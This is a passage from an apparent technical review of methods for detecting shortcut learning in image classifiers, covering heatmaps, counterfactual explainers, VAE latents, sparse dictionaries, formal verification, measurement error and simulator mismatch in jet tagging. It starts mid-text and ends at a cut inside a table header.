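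The study compares two ways of using the object's outline during training. The first either penalises influence outside the object in the heatmap or rewards a heatmap that matches the outline. The second adds copies of the images with either a uniform background or the object covered. The network should be unsure about the copies with the object covered.

To measure behaviour, the researchers tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random. They also calculated

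foreground preference = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone.

The value would be high and positive for a network that relies only on the object, and negative for one that relies only on the shortcut. The plausibility of the heatmaps was measured as the share of total influence that falls inside the object.

Training on the heatmaps made them more plausible, raising the share inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Adding images of the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. This helped most with the corner square and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less with the tint, which also covers the object and so remains when the background is removed. These results are for a ResNet-18. Results for a pretrained vision transformer were similar,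 with less room for improvement.

The researchers report each method at the setting that gave the highest accuracy with random shortcuts, so the gains are probably somewhat optimistic. The foreground preference also favours training on isolated objects, because the test shows objects on the same uniform background. Accuracy with random shortcuts doesn't have that flaw and supports the same conclusion.

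The study also measured heatmap fidelity, which is how well a heatmap identifies the pixels that affect the output. It did this by altering pixels in order of their supposed influence. If the heatmap is accurate, altering the most influential pixels first should change the answer quickly, and altering the least influential first should leave it unchanged for longer. When the background matched the item 95% of the time, training on isolated objects improved both accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six heatmap methods.

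If a network relies on the corner square, a faithful heatmap should highlight the square. That heatmap would have low plausibility despite its high fidelity, and designers could see from it that the network uses a shortcut. Training the network to produce plausible heatmaps could remove the square from the heatmap while the network continues to use it. The heatmap would then no longer be independent evidence, so anyone checking the network would need images without the shortcut.

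### Scoring counterfactual images by their factors

Counterfactual explainers search for a small edit to an image that changes the network's answer. The search can end in an adversarial example, a barely visible pattern that exploits a quirk of the network and means nothing to a person. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have focused too much on realistic images and small edits. They adapt three older criteria for explanations and use the data's known generative factors to measure two of them.

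- Fidelity requires the change to reflect the network's general behaviour. They check whether it also flips a second network, trained to imitate the first from different starting weights.
- Understandability requires few factors to change. The score is 1 minus the average change in the other factors divided by the largest change. If one factor changes by 0.8 and three others by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the score is 0.92.
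- Sufficiency requires different counterfactuals for the same image to reveal different factors. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their factor changes, so two counterfactuals that change the same factors in the same proportions score 0.

They also measured whether the counterfactuals helped to repair a network. A simulated user who knew the correct labels relabelled the generated images, the network trained on them, and the researchers calculated the share of errors that disappeared. The table compares their own method, SCE, with three others on the synthetic squares, where a program sets both the brightness of the square and that of the background:

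| Method | Flipped the network | Of these, also flipped the imitation | Understandability | Sufficiency | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 92.0% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 87.9% | 1.6% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 93.4% |

ACE has the best scores for fidelity and understandability, but those scores cover only the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded. DiME flipped both networks' predictions in about 9% of attempts. SCE makes its search easier by following a smoothed imitation of the network. Without the smoothing, it flipped the prediction for only 2% of the images.

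The differences were smaller on less artificial data. For smiling faces without a watermark, ACE flipped 99.0% of the images and SCE 81.0%, and more of ACE's changes also flipped the imitation. On the tissue slides, SCE removed 22.0% of the errors and FastDiME 16.3%. The factors were also less certain on the less artificial data. For the faces, they were another network's estimates of 40 attributes, so its mistakes could make a counterfactual look more or less sparse than it was.

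SCE explicitly prevents a new counterfactual from repeating an earlier change, and the sufficiency score is higher when changes don't repeat, so the repair results are better evidence that its images are useful. Delzer and Bender added to those results by comparing five ways of correcting biased networks. The one that uses SCE had the highest average group accuracy on six of nine datasets. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Bender also helped to develop SCE and the correction method. The method also used a classifier trained on unbiased data in place of a human expert. On one version of the tissue slides, the SCE method left the average accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, while retraining the last layer raised it to 81.8%.

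## Factors recovered by a learned model

Nearly every check so far began with a list of named factors. Most photo collections have labels but no such list. For these, a researcher can train a generative model on the images and treat the variables it learns as candidate factors.

The usual choice is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, called latent variables because the data don't record them, and the decoder turns z back into an image. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. Training maximises

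E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to penalise encodings q(z | x) that differ from p(z), in which all latent variables are independent and standard normal. A standard VAE sets β to 1. A Beta-VAE usually sets it higher, which limits how much the code can store. The hope is that the most efficient code will give each factor its own latent variable. Changing one latent variable and decoding the result shows what that variable controls.

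### Latent variables that predict the label

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, search datasets for shortcuts this way. They train a Beta-VAE with 10 or 32 latent variables, encode every image, and calculate two scores for each latent variable:

- The first score compares the variable's distributions in different classes and takes the largest Wasserstein distance between any two. This is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a variable averages −1 for good lemons and +1 for bad ones, with the same shape of distribution, the distance is 2.
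- The second score comes from a linear classifier trained to predict the label from all the latent variables. It adds up the absolute weights that the classifier gives to the variable.

A suppressor variable, like the wall's brightness in the earlier example, can score highly only on the second, because its distribution is the same in every class.

For the variables with the highest scores, the researchers decode a series of images in which the variable runs from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset. A person then decides what is changing and whether the classifier ought to use it. They found a shortcut in all six datasets they examined:

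| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemons | zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Speech recordings (ASVspoof) | silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Faces (CelebA) | gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

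Close-ups tend to show bad lemons, and more distant shots tend to show good ones. Müller and colleagues believe nobody had reported this shortcut before. Heatmaps from an ordinary classifier also highlighted the background of the good lemons. But for the faces, the heatmaps highlighted hair, forehead and eyes, which doesn't make the role of gender obvious.

The researchers conclude that a person needs to inspect only the top three latent variables. But all six datasets contained a shortcut, and several were well known, so the results don't show how many harmless correlations a person would have to reject in other data. The method also examines only the dataset, so, like Pavlak and colleagues' screening of recorded attributes, it can show that a shortcut is available but not that a particular network uses it.

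### Many lists for the same images

A more basic problem is that the images don't determine the list of factors. Suppose a program draws discs whose size u₁ and brightness u₂ are independent standard normal variables. For any angle θ, define

v₁ = u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ and v₂ = u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ.

The joint density of u₁ and u₂ depends only on u₁² + u₂², which a rotation leaves unchanged, so v₁ and v₂ are also independent standard normal variables. A second program could draw v₁ and v₂ at random, calculate size and brightness from them, and paint the disc. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies as the first. This works for any angle, so infinitely many lists of factors fit the data, and more images don't help choose between them. Rescaling turns any continuous factor into a standard normal one, so the problem also affects independent factors with other continuous distributions.

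As with the rectangles, which factors we say a network uses depends on which list of factors we choose. At 45°, raising v₂ makes the disc larger and brighter, while raising v₁ makes it larger and darker. By this list, a network that uses only brightness uses both v₁ and v₂, because brightness is not itself a factor on the list.

*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier theorem by Locatello and others showing that learning one latent variable per factor is impossible without supervision or inductive biases, which are assumptions built into the model or the data. In practice, every choice of architecture and penalty introduces some assumptions, but the existing ones don't reliably produce this one-to-one match. Results vary widely between training runs, and the good runs are hard to identify without labels.

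Shortcuts make the problem worse because they involve correlated factors, whereas a Beta-VAE is designed to find independent ones. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a single latent variable can store both shape and colour. In the COVID-19 X-rays, changing the latent variable for the patient's position also changed the appearance of the lungs.

### Labels, interventions and names

A few labels can rule out most of the wrong lists. Suppose someone records the brightness of 100 discs. In the correct list, one latent variable has a correlation of 1 with brightness and the other has a correlation near 0. After a 45° rotation, both correlations are about 0.71 in magnitude, and 100 examples are enough to distinguish this easily from the correct result. If the discs also varied in position and nobody labelled size or position, the latent variables could still mix size with position.

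Locatello and colleagues trained 23,040 autoencoders without labels on four standard datasets with known factors, then used 100 or 1,000 labelled examples to choose among them. With 100 labelled examples from dSprites, two of the three selection scores, including Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, ranked the models much as most scores did on a separate test set of 10,000 examples. The rankings still agreed well when labels had only five levels or were random 10% of the time, but less well when only two factors had labels. The researchers therefore recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. Using the labels in training as well gave better results than using them only for selection.

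The study defines the problem by assuming that the factors are independent, and a shortcut violates this assumption. The study is therefore good evidence that a few labels help, but weaker evidence that 100 labels would separate colour from shape in a biased dataset.

Interventions provide another way to choose the correct list of latent variables. If someone photographs an object twice and turns up the light in between, only the brightness differs. Only one latent variable then changes in the correct list, whereas both change in a list rotated by 45°. This method doesn't require naming the factor that changed, but it does require making sure that nothing else did. Locatello and colleagues mention interaction with the environment and video as possible sources of such information. In 2019, they knew of no quantitative evidence that these approaches improved results on the datasets they used,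 and they noted that experiments with a robot arm are slow.

Müller and colleagues rely on a person to name the latent variables. They argue that this works even when a variable mixes several factors, because the person can still notice that the patient's position is changing. That is enough for a warning, but it doesn't produce a correct list of factors. People can also misread gradual changes, as some participants did when Sixt and colleagues showed them slight changes in the background. Locatello and colleagues say that choosing a model by looking at its images is a form of supervision, which researchers should declare.

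### Letting the classifier choose the factors

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, use the trained classifier itself to choose among the lists. They divide the latent variables into α, which should influence the classifier's output Y, and β, which should account for everything else in the images. Training then looks for a decoder g that maximises

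C(α, Y) + λ × D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)).

C is the causal influence of α on the classifier's output. D measures how closely the distribution of generated images matches that of the data, and λ sets the weight of D. Without D, the decoder could change the output by generating images unlike any in the dataset.

The researchers measure causal influence with mutual information, which normally shows only association. In their model, however, α is drawn at random and independently of β, so nothing causes it. Observing a value of α therefore has the same consequences as setting it. They acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on this model being appropriate.

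Mutual information can also detect some effects that cancel out in the causal concept effect. In the earlier network that combines an object's colour with its background, colour alone has no mutual information with the output either, but colour and background together fully determine the output. The objective can therefore find this pair if α contains two variables.

The simplest example shows how the classifier settles the rotation. Let the data x consist of independent standard normal variables, such as the size and brightness of the discs, and let the probability of one class increase with aᵀx, where a lists the classifier's weights. The decoder is linear, with one variable of each kind:

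x = w_α α + w_β β + noise.

For any λ above zero, the objective is highest when w_α points in the same direction as a and w_β is perpendicular to it. The data look the same in every direction, so any perpendicular pair of equal length fits them equally well. The influence term then favours the direction in which the output changes most.

If the classifier uses only brightness, α becomes brightness. If it gives size and brightness equal weight, α becomes their sum, and raising α makes the disc larger and brighter. This correctly describes how the classifier's output changes, but it presents two factors the classifier uses as one.

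The result can also depend on λ. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues consider a classifier that gives a high output only when two perpendicular features are both high, and they allow two variables in α. When λ is small, both variables point towards the diagonal between the features, where the output changes most. A larger λ pushes them apart so that together they represent the data better. To choose the settings, they first ignore the classifier and find how many variables are needed to represent the data. They then move variables from β to α one at a time, raising λ at each step until the fit is nearly as good as before, and stop when the causal influence no longer increases.

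One test of the method used a network that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights, with one variable in α and seven in β. Changing α altered the loops that distinguish the digits, while the β variables controlled features such as thickness and slant. For a network that classifies T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomly replacing the value of an α variable reduced accuracy considerably, while replacing a β variable had almost no effect. These results show that training separated the two sets of variables as intended, but not that each α variable corresponds to a factor people would recognise.

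### Measuring an edit with other classifiers

Classifiers for named attributes can take over some of the work of identifying what changed. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, encode an image with an autoencoder and change the code z to lower the output of a base classifier f_b:

z′ = z − λ × ∂f_b/∂z.

They increase λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise. They then run a second classifier, f₁, on the decoded images before and after the edit and calculate

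relative change = (change in f₁) / (change in f_b).

A value of 1 means both outputs changed by the same amount, 0 means f₁'s output did not change, and a negative value means the outputs moved in opposite directions. Both images come from the decoder, so comparing them avoids the mismatch between original and generated images that distorted one of Goyal and colleagues' estimates.

Cohen and colleagues applied this to 40 classifiers of facial attributes. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in both the labels and the outputs, but the relative change was low, which suggests that the classifiers did not exploit the correlation. For pointy noses and smiling, the correlations were weak but the relative change was high. A table of correlations between labels would not have shown this relationship.

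As a control, the researchers added 0.3 times the arched-eyebrows classifier's output to the smiling classifier's output. In their example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. By the formula, the eyebrow term contributed 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%, of the change in the combined output, so the 0.97 is not the share of the output that comes from eyebrows.

They also compared three classifiers for Waterbirds, using separate classifiers to detect water and land in the background. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random waterbird above a random landbird. They measured it on images where the background pointed to the wrong class:

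| Training | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

GroupDRO minimises the error in the worst group, and JTT trains a second time with more weight on misclassified examples. Here JTT did slightly worse than ordinary training on every measure, although it was meant to reduce reliance on the background. The relative change and the AUC rank the three classifiers in the same order, which supports the method, though three is a very small sample.

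The second classifier may not measure the attribute in its name. Cohen and colleagues describe cow and chicken classifiers that both respond to beaches. Changing the beach would change both outputs, although neither classifier uses the other's animal. They suggest using several classifiers for each attribute, trained on different datasets. This would also help with the faces, where the 40 classifiers shared all but their last layer, so an edit that exploits a quirk of the shared layers could change many outputs at once.

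### Sparse dictionaries and the water jet

A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, whose activations others use for many tasks. Its activations can represent more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can store three concepts as directions 120° apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the direction of the activations shows which one it is.

A sparse dictionary tries to recover such directions. It writes a list of activations z as the average z̄ plus a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms:

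z ≈ z̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

Most of the coefficients c are zero for any one image. A sparse autoencoder learns the atoms and coefficients without labels by reconstructing each image's activations from a limited number of atoms.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, combine such dictionaries with a diffusion model that turns edited activations back into an image. For photographs, they use a public dictionary of 6,144 atoms for the 768 numbers that CLIP computes for each image. Their method, DiDAE, looks for the atoms that a classifier uses in four steps:

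1. Fit a linear approximation of the classifier's output to the coefficients, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining atoms are the candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, move the coefficient to the most extreme value found in a validation set. Continue only if the approximation predicts a different answer.
3. Generate the edited image and run the real classifier on it.
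4. Count a verified flip if the answer changes and the new image, when encoded again, shows that the coefficient moved in the intended direction.

The researchers first tested the approach on synthetic images, using networks trained to encode the known factors. In images of squares, a decomposition by variance recovered the brightness of the square and of the background, but it returned horizontal and vertical position as rotated mixtures because variance alone doesn't determine the axes. Images in the other synthetic dataset contained up to eight three-digit numbers, chosen from a set of 1,000. A classifier had to detect the number 128, and 713 was a misleading clue. The method ranked the atoms for these two numbers highest, and no other atom had a verified flip.

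Bender and colleagues then introduced a shortcut into photographs of fireboats and lifeboats. Earlier researchers had reported that ImageNet classifiers associate fireboats with jets of water, but a classifier trained on the original photographs was already at least 99.6% accurate, so there was nothing to repair. The team therefore kept only the fireboat training images in which the dictionary's water-jet atom was active and the lifeboat training images in which it was inactive.

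The water jet ranked first, with 92 verified flips, though the linear approximation had predicted 444. The approximation had also predicted 309 flips for an atom automatically named "hertfordshire", but only four were verified. After the researchers retrained the classifier on edited images, its accuracy on photographs without a water jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while its accuracy on those with one rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%. This suggests that retraining reduced the classifier's reliance on the jet.

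The experiment is a useful control, but it is an easy test of the dictionary because the search included the same atom that defined the shortcut. An unknown shortcut may instead be spread over many atoms or missing from the dictionary.

The researchers also report a new shortcut in a classifier trained on unaltered photographs of freight cars and passenger cars. An atom named "tracks" had 40 verified flips, but the edits often replaced the whole scene instead of adding rails, so the flips don't show that the rails alone matter. The atom seems to represent a view down a receding track, often without any car.

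Retraining raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. The test images with tracks included only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars. Classifying one more of these freight cars correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points, and one more passenger car would raise it by 1.5 points, so the improvement is weak evidence that the shortcut mattered.

### Proofs about generated images

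Formal verification can prove that a network never uses a factor on any of infinitely many images, provided that a decoder describes those images. No number of tests can prove this. Suppose a decoder sets a pixel to 0.5 + 0.3z, and a network outputs "square" whenever the pixel's value is below 1. If z lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the network outputs "square" for every z in that range. Verification software applies similar reasoning through all the layers of the decoder and the network.

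Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, checked a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained a decoder on 10,000 simulated images to draw the view from any distance and angle, then divided the possible distances and angles into small cells. For each cell, the software could prove that the network's error stayed below a chosen limit, find a distance and angle where it did not, or reach no result. The images were only 16 by 16 pixels because larger images quickly require much more computation.

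Serrano and colleagues describe their guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", which means that a proof doesn't cover images the decoder can't produce. If a decoder has learned from data in which every square is red, it may never produce a blue one. A network that uses only colour could then be proved to recognise every square the decoder produces.

Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, make the same objection to proofs that pass through a decoder. They instead add an invertible layer to the network's internal features and define the latent variables there. The software can then convert a region of latent values directly into a region of features, so it only has to check the network's last layers and uses the decoder only to display counterexamples.

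They compared the approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from faces of 128 by 128 pixels. Each of 100 queries asked whether the answer stayed the same throughout a latent region connecting two views of a face:

| Method | Proved | Found a counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Deeper decoder | 66 | 22 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 0 | 21 | 79 |
| Internal features, 64 latent variables | 95 | 5 | 0 |

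The ResNet-18 decoder produced the most realistic images of the three decoders but made the calculation too slow to complete any proof within the time limit. With internal features, successful proofs took an average of 0.4 seconds. Each method defines its own latent region, so the higher number of proofs with internal features doesn't mean that this method proved the same statements more often.

Using internal features avoids the decoder's limitations, but the latent region may still leave out changes the researcher wanted to cover, or include features that no real image would produce. On CelebA, only 34% of the counterexamples still changed the classifier's answer after the decoder turned them into images. A further search near the others found images that did. Hanspal and Lomuscio also tried varying all 32 latent variables at once, but fewer than 10% of the queries ended in a proof, even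 when each variable could move by no more than 0.01.

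## When the factors are only approximately known

A factor such as brightness may be known only approximately, from a latent variable that mostly follows it, a person's estimate, or a value that software reads from the image. Statistical tests usually assume that these values are exact. Errors in them can make a network appear to use a factor it ignores, or hide its use of a factor it relies on.

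### Noise in a measured factor

Suppose a melanoma classifier's output equals X, the irregularity of a lesion's border, and doesn't depend on Z, the lesion's asymmetry. Among melanomas, X and Z are correlated at r = 0.6. A researcher who knows this and wants to test whether the network uses asymmetry holds X fixed as well as the label. This works if X is recorded exactly, because the output can't vary once X is fixed.

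But the researcher's software measures the border from an imperfect outline. It records X* = X + noise. The reliability L is the share of the variance in X* that comes from X, say 0.8. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, the correlations among melanomas are:

- r between the output and Z
- √L between the output and X*
- r√L between Z and X*

Putting these into the formula for partial correlation gives

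(r − √L × r√L) / √((1 − L)(1 − r²L)) = r(1 − L) / √((1 − L)(1 − r²L)),

which is about 0.32. Lesions with the same recorded border still differ in their real border. The output follows those differences, and asymmetry correlates with them, so the output appears to follow asymmetry.

With 500 melanomas, a partial correlation of 0.12 is already significant at the 1% level. The false value of 0.32 lies about seven standard errors from zero, so the test confidently reports that the network uses asymmetry. As with correlated factors that are measured exactly, more data only makes the error more certain. The next table shows how little noise it takes:

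| Reliability of the recorded border | False partial correlation | Melanomas needed for a false positive nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 2,650 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 540 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 270 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 140 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 60 |

A real network's output rarely equals a single factor. If the border explains only half of the output's variance, the false correlation falls to 0.13, but a test on 500 melanomas still detects it about 60% of the time.

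Noise in the factor being tested has the opposite effect. If the record of asymmetry has a reliability of M, every correlation with asymmetry shrinks to √M times its true value, so a network that uses asymmetry may appear not to use it.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that controlling for an imprecise measure of a confounder can leave some of the confounding in place. They simulated 120 days of data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which increase in hot weather. The two had a correlation of 0.49, which disappeared when the researchers controlled for the recorded temperature. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. Over 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a significant correlation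 92% of the time.

The error can still occur with weaker relationships if the sample is large. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 examples, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a test meant to be wrong 5% of the time is wrong 25% of the time. If both factors are equally noisy, the error rate peaks at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy records hardly correlate with anything.

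If L is known, the error can be corrected by dividing the correlations that involve X*, 0.89 and 0.54, by √0.8. This gives 1 and 0.6, their values for the real border. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0, so no sign of asymmetry remains. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which generalise this correction by using separate equations for a real factor and its recorded value. These models need an estimate of L or an assumption about it.

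### A used factor that nobody listed

A missing factor is the extreme case of a noisy one. When L = 0, the record contains no information about the border, and the false correlation rises to the full 0.6. The same happens if the researcher never thought to record the border.

A longer list can make this harder to notice. Suppose a network's output equals an unlisted factor W. The list contains several other factors that each have a correlation of 0.6 with W and correlate with one another only through W. The network uses none of them, yet together they predict much of its output:

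| Listed factors | Share of the output's variance they explain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 85% |

A researcher who sees 85% would probably conclude that the list of factors is nearly complete. With a large enough sample, each factor would also appear to be used, even with all the others held fixed.

If no listed factor correlates with W, the opposite error occurs. Every test is negative and the network appears free of shortcuts, although the tests have shown only that it doesn't use the listed factors.

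A factor can go unnoticed even when someone could have looked it up. The images in the skin lesion collection HAM10000 come from two sites. In 2023, Pavlak and colleagues identified data source as a potential shortcut and believed they were the first to document it. The 2021 study of melanoma classifiers had tested 12 factors on skin images, most of them on this collection, but not source. That study read skin colour from a corner of each photograph, so if the sites used different cameras, a network that responds to the camera could appear to use skin colour.

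When a program draws the images, a researcher can search for unlisted factors directly by generating many images with the same setting for every listed factor and comparing the outputs. Any variation must come from something else, such as random noise or an unlisted setting. With photographs, the closest equivalent is to compare images whose recorded factors match, but errors in the records also make the outputs vary.

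### Wrong annotations

Even rare mistakes in annotating yes-or-no factors can matter, because tests for shortcuts depend on rare images. Of the 10,000 squares and circles in the running example, 4,750 are red squares and only 250 are blue squares. Suppose annotators get 2% of the colours wrong at random. They record 95 red squares as blue and 5 blue squares as red. Of the 340 images recorded as blue squares, 28% are really red. The colour-reading network classifies these red squares correctly, so its accuracy on blue squares appears to be 28% instead of 0%.

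Mistakes in the labels can make a perfect network look biased. Suppose the colours are recorded correctly but 2% of the shapes are wrong. Among the images recorded as squares, 2% are really circles, and most of those are blue. The shape-reading network correctly outputs "circle" for them. Within this recorded class, blue objects therefore get the output "circle" far more often than red ones, and the correlation between output and colour is 0.50.

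| Error rate | Colour-reading network: accuracy on recorded blue squares, if colours contain the errors | Shape-reading network: correlation of output with colour among recorded squares, if shapes contain the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | none |
| 1% | 16% | 0.38 |
| 2% | 28% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 |

Checking the rare groups by hand is a quick way to correct errors in colour, since it involves 340 images instead of 10,000. For errors in shape, one can re-examine the images where the network's output disagrees with the label. This check favours the network, however, because it never corrects a label when the network made the same mistake as the annotator.

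Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to fix. If annotators tend to judge people with makeup as younger, the recorded age partly reflects makeup. A network that uses makeup but not age will then appear to use age. Asking more annotators won't help if they share the tendency.

Even a seemingly harmless approximation can cause errors in large datasets. HAM10000 gives patients' ages to the nearest five years. If the real ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the rounded ages have a reliability of about 0.99. In the earlier table, 2,650 examples are enough for a likely false positive at that reliability, and HAM10000 has 10,015 images. The 2021 study avoided this problem because it tested age but didn't hold age fixed when testing other factors.

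In one psychology dataset, allowing for errors in people's ratings changed the conclusion. Westfall and Yarkoni reanalysed the answers of 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires, NEO and HEXACO, and reported how often they did various things. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists believe they measure the same three traits. In an ordinary regression, each questionnaire's version of a trait seemed to have a separate influence on many behaviours. These separate influences almost entirely disappeared once the model allowed for measurement error. Similarly, if two people rate the smiles in a set of photographs, a network that uses smiling may seem to use two different factors.

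The size of the errors depends on how people produce the ratings. According to Westfall and Yarkoni, a reliability of 0.4 is fairly typical for a single questionnaire item, while psychologists conventionally accept about 0.8 for a scale that combines several items. A dataset with one quick judgement per image is more like the single item, though some visual factors are surely easier to judge than a personality trait.

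### An inexact simulator

Factors that a program sets are exact, but the program may imitate the world poorly. Particle physicists have studied this problem for a decade because they can rarely label real collisions and so train their classifiers on simulated ones. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and the classifier must identify what each jet came from. Event generators simulate this process in stages. Quarks and gluons first split repeatedly (the parton shower), then combine into observable particles (hadronisation). The generators Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa use different approximations for these stages.

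Barnard, Dawe and colleagues (2016), in *Parton Shower Uncertainties in Jet Substructure Analyses with Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on jets simulated with Pythia to distinguish those produced by W bosons, a type of heavy particle, from ordinary background jets. The training data were about three million 25-by-25-pixel images of each kind of jet. They then tested the network on five versions of the simulated shower, all of which describe LHC data adequately. The network did best on the version it had been trained on. At strict settings that accept few W jets, it let through about twice as many background jets from either version of Herwig as from the default Pythia.

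This suggests that the network had learned peculiarities of Pythia, which Barnard and colleagues consider possible. But when they classified the jets with two conventional measurements, the jet's mass and a number that describes how clearly it has two cores, the results varied between generators by about as much. Part of the difference may therefore come from the jets themselves, if W jets and background jets look more alike in Herwig than in Pythia.

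A second network, trained on Herwig, can distinguish between these explanations. If it also does badly on Herwig jets, those jets are harder to tell apart. If it does well, the Pythia network has failed to learn something it could have learned from Herwig jets. *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger* (2017) compares two such networks and reports that both generally did better on Pythia jets. But for "stealth bosons", a hypothetical kind of particle, the Pythia network did significantly worse on Herwig jets than the Herwig network did. So either explanation can be right, depending on the task.

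*Lund Plane to Bloch (LP2B) Encoding for Object and Polarization Tagging* (2026) makes the same comparison for a quantum classifier. After training on Pythia, the classifier had an AUC of 0.609 on Herwig, almost the same as a version trained on Herwig. This is a weak test, since a classifier not far above the chance level of 0.5 has probably learned little. Many studies report only the drop in performance between generators. *A compact, interrogable Tree Tensor Network Jet Tagger on Lund declustering trees* (2026) also reports only this drop, but warns that it mixes how well a classifier generalises with how separable the classes are.

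In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025) connect the drop to particular factors. They studied a network that distinguishes jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. Its AUC was 0.902 on Pythia and 0.804 on Herwig. They also searched for a short formula that predicts the class from measured properties of the jet, and found one that uses five, including the number of particles and how they share the jet's momentum. The formula's AUC was 0.874 on Pythia and 0.801 on Herwig, where it nearly matched the network.

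Physicists already knew that these two properties depend on the model of hadronisation. Vent and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to shifts in those properties, not to hidden correlations within the network. This explanation is plausible because a formula with no hidden parts loses accuracy too. But the formula's loss doesn't show that the network lost accuracy for the same reasons, because they did not shift one property at a time. The network also lost more accuracy than the formula did.

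An inexact simulator can distort the physical conclusions drawn from a classifier as well as its accuracy. In *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging*, Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025) trained a large and a small network on jets simulated with Pythia, then used them to estimate the share of quark jets in a mixed sample. They used Herwig jets in place of real data. To calibrate the estimates, they trained further networks to distinguish Pythia jets from Herwig jets and reweighted the samples to match.

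| Network | True share | Estimate, Pythia jets | Estimate, Herwig jets | Herwig jets after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.296 | 0.529 ± 0.006 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.253 | 0.125 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.50 | 0.504 | 0.336 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.258 | 0.157 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

Both networks recover the true shares almost exactly within Pythia, so tests there don't reveal the problem. Gambhir and colleagues conclude that calibration corrects the small network but not the large one. The table supports this for a true share of 0.25. For 0.50, the two networks have similar errors after calibration (0.029 and 0.022), and the small network passes partly because its margin of error is wider.

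More generally, Gambhir and colleagues found that more complex networks were more accurate but lost more accuracy on Herwig. *Hadronic decay branching ratio measurements of the Higgs boson at future colliders* (2026) found a similar effect from adding training data. With 10,000 training events, results on the two generators were almost the same, but as the training set grew, they diverged for events with four jets. However, *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) compared GN2, a classifier used by the ATLAS experiment at the LHC, with its much simpler predecessor and found no additional dependence on the generator.

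A peculiarity of the simulator acts as a factor missing from the researcher's list. Because the list comes from the same simulator, a network that relies on the peculiarity can appear to use only the intended factors. Conversely, a sound network can appear to rely on a shortcut if its accuracy drops on other data only because the new examples are harder.

### Factors without an agreed definition

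The symmetry of a lesion is not a quantity that everyone would calculate in the same way. For their 2021 study, Reimers and colleagues had to turn the dermatologists' scores into formulas before they could test classifiers:

| Factor | Dermatologists' score | Automatic measure |
|---|---|---|
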